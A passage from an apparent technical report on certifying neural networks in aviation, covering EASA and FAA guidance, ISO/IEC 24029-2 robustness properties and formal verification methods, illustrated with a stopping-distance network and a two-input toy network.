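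Objective LM-04 asks for a limit on the generalisation gap, the difference between the error that developers measured and the error to expect in service. A bound of this kind is a statement about probability: with a chance of at least 1 − δ, the gap is smaller than some tolerance ε. One classical version quoted by EASA is

gap < √[(d·log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N]

where N is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a family of models can fit. More data tightens the bound and a more flexible model loosens it.

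Suppose d is 10,000, N is one million and δ is 1%. With natural logarithms, the bound is about 0.23, so a network that made no mistakes on its training data could still be wrong in up to 23% of cases in service. Reducing the bound to 1% would take about 1.2 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that for large models the values are "often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data".

Alternatively, it offers a bound calculated from separate test data, which does not depend on the model's complexity. With a million independent test cases, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives 99% confidence that the true error rate is at most about 0.15 percentage points above the measured one. This bound is far better, but it requires a large test set with the same distribution as real landings.

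Even a tight bound describes only average performance. The stopping-distance network is wrong between 140 and 142 knots, which is 2.5% of the range from 100 to 180 knots. If landing speeds were spread evenly across that range, the network would be right 97.5% of the time. An applicant could report that figure with high confidence, and an aircraft landing at between 140 and 142 knots could still run off the runway.

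### Stability, robustness and the place of formal methods

EASA uses "stability" for a model's response to ordinary fluctuations in its input, such as sensor noise, and "robustness" for its behaviour in adverse conditions, such as fog or an input unlike anything in the training data. The ISO/IEC definition of robustness covers both. A one-knot sensor error is an ordinary fluctuation, so in EASA's terms the dip at 141 knots is a stability fault.

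LM-02 requires the developer to set acceptable levels in advance, using perturbations that are realistic for the domain. A suitable limit might be that a one-knot error must not change the estimate by more than 30 m. The network fails this limit because its estimate drops by 790 m between 140 and 141 knots, but a test would detect the failure only if it covered those speeds.

LM-12 requires the applicant to verify stability across the whole operational design domain, which seems to call for proof, but the anticipated evidence is a finite set of verification cases, which cannot include every speed. EASA instead names formal methods under LM-13, where it calls them promising but apparently limited to local evaluations, meaning guarantees around individual inputs. It also suggests a more modest use, in which an optimisation tool searches for inputs that fool the network and the developer adds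 them to the training data. This may improve the network, but failing to find more such inputs does not prove that none exist unless the tool is complete.

The strongest wording on formal methods is in IMP-06, which covers converting the trained network to run on the aircraft's computer. EASA expects this step to require specific verification methods, "e.g. formal methods". Elsewhere, it also allows the applicant to run the same test set on the network before and after conversion and compare the results. Issue 02 therefore gives an applicant grounds for proposing a proof, but unlike DO-333, which covers conventional code, it does not list the objectives that the proof would satisfy.

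EASA also needed a substitute for structural coverage. Under LM-16, the applicant confirms that performance evaluation has covered all pairs of operating parameters and that stability verification has covered the whole domain. If four parameters are each divided into 20 intervals, there are 2,400 combinations for pairs of parameters and 160,000 for all four together. Testing the pairs is practical, but may miss a fault that appears only when a heavy aircraft lands fast on a wet runway. EASA adds objectives on explaining the model to its developers, to support confidence that it has no unintended function. Where uncertainty remains, EASA expects the applicant to mitigate the risk in the surrounding system.

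### Levels A and B are excluded for now

EASA will initially accept a network trained on labelled examples only if its constituent contains no Level A or B item. For networks trained without labels, it will accept only Level D. It will not yet accept networks that continue to learn in service. The agency set these restrictions because it has limited operational experience with the guidance and because some of the hardest objectives have no means of compliance yet.

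The "Level 1 & 2" in the paper's title describe how much authority a system has and are unrelated to these letters. Level 1 AI assists people, who make the decisions and carry them out. Level 2 can also act by itself while a person oversees it and can override it. Level 3 has full authority. The stopping-distance function is only Level 1, since it gives the crew an estimate, but the safety team graded a wrong estimate as hazardous, so the function needs Level B software and EASA would reject it.

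EASA does not allow a reduction in assurance level for items inside an AI/ML constituent, so the team can't lower the level by arguing that several independent parts would all have to fail. The team could instead calculate the distance with conventional code, or redesign the function so that a wrong estimate does less harm.

### How binding the European documents are

None of the European documents yet binds an applicant in general. Their status in early December 2026 is:

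| Document | Status | Effect on an applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 02 | Published March 2024 | Not binding in itself; EASA can apply it to a project |
| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | Draft of June 2026 | Shows where the guidance is heading |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal of November 2025 | None until EASA adopts a final text |
| Second notice | Planned for 2026; still to come in September | None |
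| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft; publication due 31 December 2026 | None until published and accepted by an authority |

EASA describes Issue 02 as a first set of usable objectives that is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". The objectives have no general legal force, but EASA can refer to them in a Certification Review Item, a document that records how one project will deal with a particular issue. They can then become the basis for that project.

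EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 for a ten-week consultation that ended on 12 August. It adds symbolic AI, Level 3 systems and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. It is the last concept paper planned under the agency's current roadmap.

EASA is developing the formal rules separately. It consults on new regulatory material through a Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA), and it drew up NPA 2025-07 in response to the European Union's AI Act. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for this rulemaking, bases the work on Issue 02. The notice covers Level 1 and Level 2 AI, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

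NPA 2025-07 sets out a general framework for all of aviation. The comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet published its responses (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second notice is meant to connect the framework to the existing rules for each domain, so an aircraft manufacturer can't yet see exactly how the new material will affect a type certificate.

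### The unfinished industry standard

SAE International and EUROCAE have had a joint committee on AI since 2019. Its main project is a standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, that is meant to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for software. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish it in June 2026, according to slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025). That date has passed, and EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, still lists the standard as a draft. Reports with supporting information and use cases are due in mid-2027.

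Bezzecchi and colleagues described the draft in 2025 as having a W-shaped process like EASA's and leaving the existing software and hardware standards unchanged. The first edition is limited to Levels C and D because the committee could not agree on initial guidance for A and B. Under the draft, developers must assess after integration whether the deployed model is faithful to the trained one, because checking each software or hardware item separately can't establish this. The description does not mention formal methods, so it gives an applicant no basis for expecting credit for a proof.

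EASA and the FAA both take part in the work, and both have reservations. EASA worries that the standard will arrive too late to support its rulemaking. It also wants the standard to cover air traffic systems as well as aircraft, and to reflect a wide range of industrial practice. The FAA's objection is more basic. It thinks the draft concentrates on the development process and includes too little on evaluating the resulting network.

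### Why the FAA decides case by case

The FAA expects its existing rules on aircraft systems to be adequate for networks that do not change in service. Those rules require a system to perform its intended function without unacceptable hazards. There is no agreed way to show that a network complies, so the FAA settles the method with each applicant in an issue paper, which records a novel certification question and how the applicant will resolve it.

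The applicant starts by describing the network, its operational design domain, the training data and process, and the test results. The applicant and the authority then agree on a method of compliance. The first example was a Level D function from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot.

The agency doubts that one guideline could define the right evidence for every use of AI, because the uses vary so much and no one has much experience with them. It would rather learn from real projects, starting with low-risk functions and small uncrewed aircraft, and turn the results into general policy later. It also worries that demanding too much at the lower levels would keep companies from gaining the experience they will need at the higher levels.

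EASA puts more weight on telling applicants early what it will expect. It also has to implement the AI Act, so it could hardly wait for cases to accumulate. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) argues that machine learning needs early regulatory engagement because its behaviour depends on data, is hard to specify through successive requirements, and may be sensitive to changes in context.

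The FAA admits that uncertainty about acceptable methods under the case-by-case route is a barrier to bringing products to market. An issue paper agreed with one company may be of little help to the next. A bill in the U.S. Congress would require the agency to publish a plan for improving the issue paper process and creating stable policy where practicable.

The FAA has described six characteristics for which applicants should set requirements and provide evidence from the deployed system, rather than detailed process objectives. Bezzecchi and colleagues list them as the model's precision, its behaviour inside and outside its domain, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to changes in the input, and the completeness of the data. Of these, the sensitivity requirement is the one that would reveal the dip at 141 knots.

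The FAA seems right that a careful process is not enough, since a developer could manage the data perfectly and still produce the stopping-distance network. But the two authorities differ less than their strategies suggest. EASA also requires evidence of the inference model's performance, stability and robustness, and it too handles early applications through project-specific documents. The practical difficulty for manufacturers is satisfying both authorities. Bezzecchi and colleagues, whose employers have an interest in avoiding duplicated certification, warn that it could make the technology too expensive to use.

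The FAA has so far offered less on formal methods than EASA. Its roadmap treats them as a research topic and suggests that new assurance methods may include criteria for choosing suitable formal methods. The agency is also working with NASA on a more general approach, to which Holloway has contributed. Under this approach, a developer argues directly that a system's intended behaviour is right, that the system implements it correctly and that the system is innocuous. In 2024 the FAA thought that harmonised methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years if industry and government did the necessary research.

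## Stating domains and properties under ISO/IEC 24029

EASA and the FAA both want evidence of how a network responds to small changes in its input. A proof tool needs an exact set of inputs and a statement about the outputs that is either true or false, rather than a phrase like "stable over the whole domain". Clause 5 of the ISO/IEC standard on formal methods describes how to write the set and the statement.

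### The parts of the series

The 24029 series has three parts. Part 1 is a technical report that gives background and sets no requirements. In it, ISO/IEC (2021) classifies the available methods as statistical, formal or empirical. ISO/IEC published Part 2, a 23-page international standard on formal methods, in August 2023.

Part 3, on statistical methods, is still a draft. Voting closed on 28 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's listing of the project, and ISO/IEC still showed the draft at that stage in June. The draft is meant to complement Part 2. ISO/IEC describes formal methods as suited to conditions that vary locally, and statistical methods as able to explore those conditions more widely.

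The related ISO/IEC 42119-3, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), covers verification and validation of whole AI systems, including their conventional components. It groups formal methods with simulation and evaluation as kinds of analysis that complement testing. It also lists ISO/IEC 24029-2 among the standards that recommend formal methods for certain safety-critical systems. This seems to overstate Part 2, which covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods, not when a project needs them. The final draft of 42119-3 went back to its committee in October 2025.

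Under Part 2, the assessor models the network mathematically, states a requirement in the same terms, and applies a formal method, which gives a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. Clause 5 covers the requirement.

### Describing the domain

ISO/IEC defines a domain as the set of possible inputs to a network, described by attributes of its environment. An attribute is any characteristic, numerical or not, that people or instruments can distinguish. For a network that captures faces, the standard's example includes a face at least 40 by 40 pixels, with more than 70% of it visible.

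The stopping-distance network has only one attribute, the ground speed. The domain describes the inputs the network receives, so it has to account for sensor error. If the aircraft lands at between 100 and 180 knots and the sensor can read up to one knot high or low, the domain has to run from 99 to 181 knots. EASA's operational design domain describes the conditions of use, so an assessor who copies its limits into a proof could leave out inputs that the network will receive.

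Part 2 calls a domain bounded only if it contains a finite number of objects. This differs from ordinary mathematical usage, in which the interval from 99 to 181 is bounded even though it contains infinitely many numbers. The speed range qualifies under Part 2 because the sensor sends whole multiples of 1/64 knot, which gives 82 × 64 + 1 = 5,249 possible readings.

An assessor could test all 5,249. Four inputs of the same resolution would have about 760 trillion combinations, and images have far more. A colour image with n pixels and 8 bits per colour can take 256³ⁿ values, so even an image of 100 by 100 pixels has about 10⁷²²⁴⁷ possibilities. That domain is also bounded in the standard's sense, so a bounded domain can still be too large to test exhaustively. For a proof, it matters more that each attribute has a lower and an upper limit, as Part 2 recommends.

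### Stability

Stability is the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change. Clause 5 describes this and the other properties in words, so the assessor has to supply the formulas.

Suppose a second version of the network acts as a classifier, a network that chooses between labels. It calculates the stopping distance as before, but only tells the crew whether a runway of 1,200 m is "long enough" or "too short". The right answer changes at 120 knots. For a classifier, a stability criterion establishes whether one particular decision holds for every input in the domain. If D is the domain and c is the expected label, this is

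for every x in D, label(x) = c

The assessor can't apply this criterion to the full range from 99 to 181 knots, because a correct classifier would give both labels there. From 121 to 181 knots, the label should always be "too short". The criterion fails on this range because the network outputs "long enough" between about 140.25 and 141.73 knots. A complete tool would return one of those speeds as a counterexample.

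For a regression network, which produces a number instead of a label, the output will rarely stay exactly the same. A reasonable version of the criterion allows a tolerance δ around a reference value y:

for every x in D, |f(x) − y| ≤ δ

ISO/IEC considers stability criteria well suited to domains where the expected answer is similar throughout. But the stopping distance should rise from 990 m at 99 knots to 1,810 m at 181 knots, so even a perfect network would fail any tight stability criterion over the whole domain.

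The standard also recommends against using stability on chaotic systems, where a tiny change in the input should cause a large change in the output. It still allows an assessor to use stability to compare two networks for such systems.

### Sensitivity

Sensitivity is the extent to which the output varies when the inputs change. AZSTAND's *Süni intellekt (Sİ)* (2024), the Azerbaijani version of Part 2, describes sensitivity criteria as particularly suitable for regression and interpolation. The criterion usually takes the form of a limit on variation, so the assessor doesn't need to know the right answer for every input:

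for every x and x′ in D with |x − x′| ≤ ε, |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ

Here ε is the size of the perturbation and δ is the largest change the assessor will accept. With ε at one knot and δ at 30 m, a perfect network would pass, because its estimate would change by only 10 m. The actual network fails at the dip, where its estimate changes by up to 810 m per knot.

Part 2 also allows open-ended questions about stability, such as how large the stable domain is. For the sensitivity limit, the answer is more useful to the developer than a failure result because it shows that the network meets the limit from 99 to about 140.04 knots and from about 141.98 to 181 knots. The developer could retrain the network, or use it only in those two ranges and switch to a conventional calculation between them.

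A network can have very low sensitivity and still be wrong. One that answered 1,400 m at every speed would pass with any value of δ, although an aircraft landing at 180 knots needs 1,800 m. The assessor should therefore also state the 50 m accuracy requirement as a property:

for every v in D, |f(v) − 10v| ≤ 50

Clause 5 allows this, since it describes its list of properties as not exhaustive. The sensitivity limit also rules out errors that the accuracy property allows. An estimate that is 50 m too high at 120 knots and 50 m too low at 121 knots would be accurate enough at both speeds, but it would fall by 90 m when it should rise by 10 m.

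Clause 5 also covers relevance, which ranks inputs by how much they influence the output and matters mainly for explaining a network's decisions.

### Local and global properties

The formulas above can apply to a small region or to everything the network might receive. A local property concerns the surroundings of one sample from the test data. For the regression network, with a sample x₀, it could be

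for every x with |x − x₀| ≤ ε, |f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ δ

Suppose the test data contains landings at 105, 115, 125 and so on up to 175 knots. With a perturbation of one knot and a limit of 30 m, all eight proofs succeed, but together they cover 16 of the 82 knots in the domain and miss the dip. A proof around a sample at 140 knots would have found it, because the region extends to 141, whereas a test at exactly 140 knots gives the correct distance. The proofs are therefore better than testing the samples alone, but the result still depends on which samples are in the data.

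ISO/IEC acknowledges the drawback that a local guarantee does not extend to other samples. Part 2 describes a stability criterion as applying throughout "a specific domain", not just to a set of examples such as the validation data. In a local proof, however, that domain is only the small region around one sample. A report that states "stability proved over the domain" without defining the region could easily mislead an authority.

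A global property holds for every possible input. The sensitivity formula in the previous subsection is global if D is the full range from 99 to 181 knots, and proving it would rule out the dip anywhere in that range.

A workable global property for the classifier has to leave a gap around 120 knots, where the label is supposed to change. If the property instead required that no one-knot change ever alter the label, the label at 99 knots would have to match the label at 100, which would have to match the label at 101, and so on up to 181. Only a network that always gave the same answer could pass.

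According to ISO/IEC, assessors verify local properties more often than global ones because local properties are easier to specify. Global properties are practical when each input has a meaning, as in aircraft collision avoidance systems, where an engineer can state the valid range of a distance or a closing speed. Valid values are harder to define when the individual inputs have no such meaning. Each pixel of a camera image may lie between 0 and 255, but nearly all the images that fit those limits are random noise, and nobody can write limits on individual pixels that pick out the pictures of runways.

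For images, the standard's example is therefore a local property. If the network correctly labels a picture as a car, it should give the same label when the picture is rotated by up to 5 degrees. The rotation represents a real-world change, such as a slight tilt of the camera, but proving the property doesn't show how well it represents that change.

### Reachability

Reachability concerns what happens over time when the network's output affects its next input, whereas stability and sensitivity concern single outputs. The property is whether an AI agent (a system that senses its environment and acts on it) can enter a specified set of states, which may be failures to avoid or targets to reach.

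The stopping-distance network only informs the crew, so it has no loop of this kind. But suppose an automatic system uses the classifier to decide when to land on the 1,200 m runway. Once a second, the system reads the speed and runs the classifier. If the output is "long enough", it commits to landing; otherwise it slows the aircraft by one knot and tries again. The unsafe states are those in which the system has committed to landing at more than 120 knots.

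To state the property, the assessor needs a model g of how the environment responds, a set S₀ of starting states and a set U of unsafe ones:

s(t + 1) = g(s(t), f(s(t)))

for every s(0) in S₀ and every t up to T, s(t) is not in U

Every starting speed above 142 knots violates this. The band of wrong answers is about 1.5 knots wide, so an aircraft that slows in one-knot steps can't skip it.

The result changes if the aircraft slows by two knots per second. From 146 knots, the system reads 144, 142 and 140, misses the band and eventually commits at 120, as it should. From 145, it reads 143 and then 141, and commits far too early. The network is the same in both cases, so a reachability proof depends heavily on the model of the environment, and the assessor has to justify that model too.

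AZSTAND notes that formal methods can also find the starting states from which the property holds. In this example, whole-number speeds above 142 knots are safe if they are even and unsafe if they are odd. This pattern would be an unusual operating limit, but it would be very useful for diagnosing the fault. If the environment is random, for instance because of gusts, the criterion becomes a limit on the probability of reaching U.

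Reachability can express safety goals that go beyond single inputs and outputs. For a collision avoidance network, the goal could be that the aircraft never collides, given a particular model of how other aircraft move. This is closer to what a safety team cares about than a limit on how much one output may vary.

### Requirements and recommendations

In ISO and IEC documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Anyone who claims to conform to Part 2 must satisfy every applicable requirement but can depart from a recommendation. The table covers clause 5 up to the start of its provisions on sensitivity.

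| Subject | Required ("shall") | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Clearly defined attributes determine it | The description is sufficient for the task; the training data is representative of the data in use; the attributes have limits |
| Stability property | The assessor states one in order to prove that the network still performs well with noisy inputs | The expected behaviour has some regularity |
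| Stability criterion | It defines at least the input values, the output values and the expected property | Use it for classification and other decisions |
| Sensitivity analysis | It covers a domain, if its purpose is to determine whether the network stays bounded | None |
| Comparison of networks by stability | The task, domain and objective are the same | None |

ISO/IEC's 2022 draft only explained that a domain "needs to be" determined by clear attributes to be of practical use. The published standard made this a requirement, and did the same for the conditions for comparing networks.

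The requirement to cover a domain is the most valuable one for aviation. EASA's verification cases could not satisfy a Part 2 stability criterion unless they included every input.

Most of the other requirements concern what the assessor writes down. An assessor could define the domain and outputs perfectly, allow the distance to vary by 5,000 m, and obtain a valid proof. The proof would satisfy the "shall" provisions in the table without showing whether the function is safe.

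### What the assessor has to decide

Clause 5 does not set a pass mark or specify how large a perturbation to consider, and the rotation of 5 degrees is only an example. It does not connect any property to an assurance level, so it gives no reason to treat a Level B function differently from a Level D one. It refers to formal methods that can check the criteria but does not require evidence that the tool is reliable.

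These choices can decide whether a network passes. Suppose the developer of the stopping-distance network keeps the limit of 30 m but sets the perturbation to 1/64 knot, the smallest step the sensor can report. The output can then change by at most 810/64 m, or about 12.7 m. A sound proof shows that the network meets a global sensitivity criterion, even though it still gives a stopping distance of 610 m at 141 knots.

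The perturbation should be based on evidence of how wrong the input can be in service. The figure of 1/64 knot is the sensor's resolution, not its error, though it is easy to defend on paper because it comes from the data sheet. The limit should come from the safety assessment, which shows how wrong the output can be before it endangers the aircraft. Part 2 understandably sets no fixed values, because it can't provide them for every industry that might use it. An authority therefore has to review the numbers as carefully as the proof.

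The draft of Part 3 goes a little further by requiring assessors to set thresholds before most kinds of statistical assessment and to justify their choice in the documentation. This would make it harder to pick a convenient perturbation after seeing the results. Because the thresholds depend on the task, the domain and existing good practice, the assessor still chooses them.

### Errors in the published text

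Three changes between the 2022 draft and the published standard appear to be mistakes.

The worst error concerns sensitivity. A note in ISO/IEC's draft explained sensitivity as responding to a change in the input when that change is informative. The note in the ISO/IEC standard describes a more sensitive network as "less likely to change its outputs" in that situation, which contradicts the definition directly above it. The drafters probably reused the wording of the note on stability and forgot to reverse it. AZSTAND's Azerbaijani version repeats the error.

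The standard also defines "model checking" as the "formal expression of a theory". The draft gave this as the definition of "model", with "model checking" in brackets to show the field it applied to. Model checking is a method of analysis, so the published definition makes no sense. The Azerbaijani translator seems to have tried to fix it with a phrase that means roughly "proof of the formal confirmation of a theory".

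The third change is to the draft's statement that changes in the environment, such as different lighting, are typically not expected to change the network's output. The published text replaces "output" with "robustness". A reader could take this to mean that robustness normally survives such changes, but the assessment is supposed to find out whether it does.

Part 3 may add to the confusion. In Part 2, a network with high sensitivity is one whose output varies a lot. ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3 describes sensitivity as the ability to keep outputs within a certain neighbourhood, or the variation of the model's confidence, when inputs vary. Under the first description, high sensitivity would be good. The draft calls its concepts only "partly aligned" with those in Part 2. An assessor who uses both parts should give the formula, with its values of ε and δ, rather than call a network's sensitivity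 "high" or "low".

### Legal weight

ISO/IEC 24029-2 is voluntary, but Denmark, Norway, India and Australia have adopted it unchanged as a national standard, and Britain also publishes it.

Its status in the European Union is less settled. ISO/IEC prepared it with the AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, which suggests that the two bodies intended to adopt it. They adopted Part 1 as a technical report, according to CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). In December 2024, the project record for Part 2, CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, still listed a European standard in development, with no progress since January 2023.

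British publications also suggest, though not conclusively, that no European version of ISO/IEC 24029-2 existed in August 2024. The July 2022 British draft carried the letters EN, which mark a European standard, but the British version published in August 2024 did not.

The European Union's AI Act includes robustness among its requirements for high-risk systems. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. A harmonised standard must be a European standard written at the European Commission's request, and the Commission must cite it in the EU's Official Journal. An ISO/IEC standard doesn't become harmonised because it is international or because individual countries adopt it.

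Even a harmonised version would not automatically be accepted for aircraft, because EASA is implementing the Act through its own aviation rules. For now, an applicant who wants to rely on Part 2 has to propose it for each project, in an FAA issue paper or an EASA Certification Review Item. The proposal would need to include the domain, the formulas and the reasons for each number, because the standard supplies none of them.

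## Proving a robustness property of a neural network

Once an assessor has specified a domain, a perturbation and a property, a program called a verifier can try to determine whether the property holds for every input in the set. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) defines a verifier by the same three results that ISO/IEC 24029-2 allows for: a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network once.

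Inconclusive results have two causes. Some methods are fast but compute only approximate bounds on the network's output, which may be too loose to show whether the property holds. Complete methods would eventually reach an answer, but they can take so long that users set a time limit. De Palma and colleagues point out that such time limits make even a complete verifier incomplete in practice.

### A network small enough to check by hand

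The stopping-distance network has only one input, so it can't show what happens when two inputs move at once. The following network has two inputs and two hidden units:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = h1 − h2

Suppose h1 is a classifier's score for the correct label and h2 is its score for the only other label. The classifier is then right whenever y > 0. At the sample input (1, 0.5), h1 is 1.5, h2 is 0.5 and y is 1. The local robustness property is that y stays positive when each input moves by up to ε:

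for every x1 in [1 − ε, 1 + ε] and x2 in [0.5 − ε, 0.5 + ε], y > 0

A classifier with more labels needs one such property for each wrong label.

### Searching for a counterexample

Many tools start by attacking the network, because a single counterexample disproves the property. A common attack is projected gradient descent. The tool computes which small change to the input lowers y fastest, takes a step in that direction, moves back inside the permitted set if the step left it, and repeats.

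Near the sample input, both hidden units are active (the sums inside them are positive), so y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2. Since y depends only on x2, the attack leaves x1 at 1 and lowers x2 as far as ε allows. With ε = 0.6 it reaches (1, −0.1), where h1 is 0.9, h2 is 1.1 and y is −0.2, so the property is false.

With ε = 0.3 the attack stops at (1, 0.2), where y is 0.4. This does not prove the network robust, since an attack on a more complicated network can easily miss a counterexample. The annual competition for verifiers includes a set of 60 queries, some with deliberately hidden counterexamples. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a tool that relied on plain gradient descent found none of these counterexamples, while the best tool found 45.

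### Interval propagation

The simplest way to get a proof is to push whole ranges through the network, as abstract interpretation does for ordinary code. With ε = 0.3, x1 lies in [0.7, 1.3] and x2 in [0.2, 0.8]. Then:

x1 + x2 lies in [0.9, 2.1], so h1 does too

x1 − x2 lies in [−0.1, 1.1], so h2 lies in [0, 1.1]

y ≥ 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2

The bound is sound, since y really is never below −0.2, but it doesn't show that y is positive. The result is inconclusive.

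The bound is loose because it combines two cases that can't occur together. h1 reaches its minimum of 0.9 only when x1 is 0.7, while h2 reaches its maximum of 1.1 only when x1 is 1.3. Intervals do not record that both units use the same x1. The same weakness causes false alarms in code such as b + (a − b).

Larger weights make the problem much worse. For the stopping-distance network between 99 and 181 knots, interval propagation bounds the output between −63,010 m and 65,810 m, although the actual output stays between 610 m and 1,810 m. However, interval propagation takes little more computation than running the network, and other methods require its ranges as a starting point.

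### Linear relaxation

A better method tracks how each unit depends on the inputs. This is easy for a unit that is always active, such as h1, which equals x1 + x2. It is harder for h2 because x1 − x2 can be negative or positive, so the unit can return either zero or x1 − x2. Researchers call such a unit unstable.

Suppose the sum z inside an unstable unit lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above. The graph of ReLU(z) bends at zero, but it stays below the straight line that joins its two ends:

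ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

For h2, l is −0.1 and u is 1.1, so h2 ≤ (11/12)·(x1 − x2 + 0.1). Since y subtracts h2, an upper limit on h2 gives a lower limit on y:

y ≥ (x1 + x2) − (11/12)·(x1 − x2 + 0.1) = (1/12)·x1 + (23/12)·x2 − 11/120

Each input now appears only once, so neither can take two values at the same time. The right-hand side is smallest at x1 = 0.7 and x2 = 0.2, where it is 0.35. So y ≥ 0.35, which proves the property for ε = 0.3.

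An upper limit on y requires a line below the graph of ReLU(z) instead. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid, but the choice of α can affect how tight the limit is. With α = 0 the calculation gives y ≤ 2.1, but with α = 1 it gives y ≤ 1.6, which is the true maximum. A deep network has a slope to choose for every unstable unit. α,β-CROWN, a verifier from a team led by the University of Illinois, adjusts the slopes automatically to get the tightest bound it can.

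### Exact encodings

Linear relaxation replaces the bend in the activation function's graph with straight lines. An exact encoding keeps the bend and passes the problem to a general-purpose solver.

One kind of solver handles mixed-integer programs, which are sets of linear equations and inequalities where some variables must be whole numbers. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, describe the usual encoding of a ReLU. For h2 with ε = 0.3, it is

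x1 − x2 = h2 − s, with h2 ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0

h2 ≤ 1.1·(1 − t) and s ≤ 0.1·t, with t equal to 0 or 1

If t is 0, s must be 0 and h2 equals x1 − x2, so the unit is active. If t is 1, h2 must be 0 and the unit is inactive. The solver minimizes h1 − h2 and returns 0.4.

The constants 1.1 and 0.1 come from interval propagation. Larger constants would also be correct, but they would slow the solver down. Solvers usually begin by letting t take any value between 0 and 1, which with these constants gives exactly the 0.35 bound from linear relaxation. If both constants were 100, this first bound would be about −49. The encoding also needs limits on every input, which is a practical reason to follow the ISO/IEC 24029-2 recommendation that attributes have limits.

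The other kind of solver works on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines logical search with arithmetic. It looks for an input that breaks the property, in this case one with y ≤ 0. If h2 is active, y is 2·x2, which is at least 0.4. If h2 is inactive, y is x1 + x2, which is at least 0.9. Both cases contradict y ≤ 0, so the property holds.

When a network has many units, the solver saves time by recording why each attempt failed. In the stopping-distance network, the unit that switches on at 141 knots can't be active while the one that switches on at 140 is inactive. Once a solver has recorded this conflict, it can skip every combination that contains it. NeuralSAT, another of the competition's tools, uses this method. Several solvers for ordinary logic problems used it long before anyone applied it to networks.

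### Branch and bound

Most of the leading verifiers alternate between calculating quick bounds and splitting the problem. De Palma and colleagues set out the procedure, which amounts to this:

1. Start a list of open problems that contains only the original one.
2. Take a problem from the list and search for a counterexample. If the search finds one, stop.
3. Calculate a lower bound on y. If it is positive, this problem is finished.
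4. Otherwise, split the problem into two smaller ones and add both to the list.
5. If the list is empty, the property holds.

With ε = 0.45, linear relaxation gives y ≥ −0.1, which is inconclusive, so the tool splits on h2. When h2 is active, y = 2·x2 ≥ 0.1, and when it is inactive, y = x1 + x2 ≥ 0.6. Both bounds are positive, so the property holds. With ε = 0.3, the same split gives lower bounds of 0.4 and 0.9. The minimum is exactly 0.4, because y reaches that value at (1, 0.2).

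The table shows the lower bound on y from each method.

| ε | Intervals | Linear relaxation | After splitting on h2 (exact) | Does the property hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.35 | 0.4 | Yes |
| 0.45 | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0.1 | Yes |
| 0.6 | −1.4 | −0.55 | −0.2 | No |

A negative number in the exact column proves that the property fails, but in the other columns it does not. Intervals can prove the property up to ε = 0.25, linear relaxation up to about 0.42, and splitting up to 0.5, where the property stops being true. So the largest perturbation for which an applicant reports a successful proof depends on the tool as well as the network.

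A tool can also split the inputs instead of the units. With ε = 0.3, cutting the range of x1 in half is enough for plain intervals to succeed, as each half gives y ≥ 0.1. With ε = 0.45, plain intervals need at least ten slices of that range, whereas splitting on h2 took two cases. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and cutting each one once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. De Palma and colleagues therefore prefer to split on units when there are many inputs.

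### Choosing a method

It makes sense to start with the methods that need the least computation. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, tests a fixed number of sample inputs, then computes a rough approximation of the network's outputs, then tighter ones, and finally an exact result where feasible. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and units on larger ReLU networks. α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming only for smaller networks, and takes the constants in the program from linear-relaxation bounds.

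For an aircraft function with a few physical inputs, splitting the inputs is probably the best first approach. Engineers can also read the result, because each box is a range of speeds or distances. For a network that processes camera images, splitting on units is the realistic option.

If the result is still inconclusive, the assessor can allow more time, try another tool or divide the domain. The developer can also retrain the network to make proofs easier. A smaller ε is an option only if it still covers the sensor's error.

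The assessor should also check that the method is sound, because some tools report results as proofs when they are not. SobolBox, which also entered the competition, estimates the range of outputs from samples, and its developer describes the resulting proofs as "high-confidence but unsound". NNV has an option for large networks that offers only probabilistic guarantees. Neither would count as formal analysis under the DO-333 definition. Even a sound algorithm can give a wrong result because of rounding errors when a computer runs it.

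### Why the exact problem is NP-complete

A network with k unstable units has up to 2ᵏ combinations of active and inactive units, and branch and bound may have to examine a large share of them. Complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that no algorithm is fast on every network.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than a power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Here the yes-or-no question is whether a counterexample exists.

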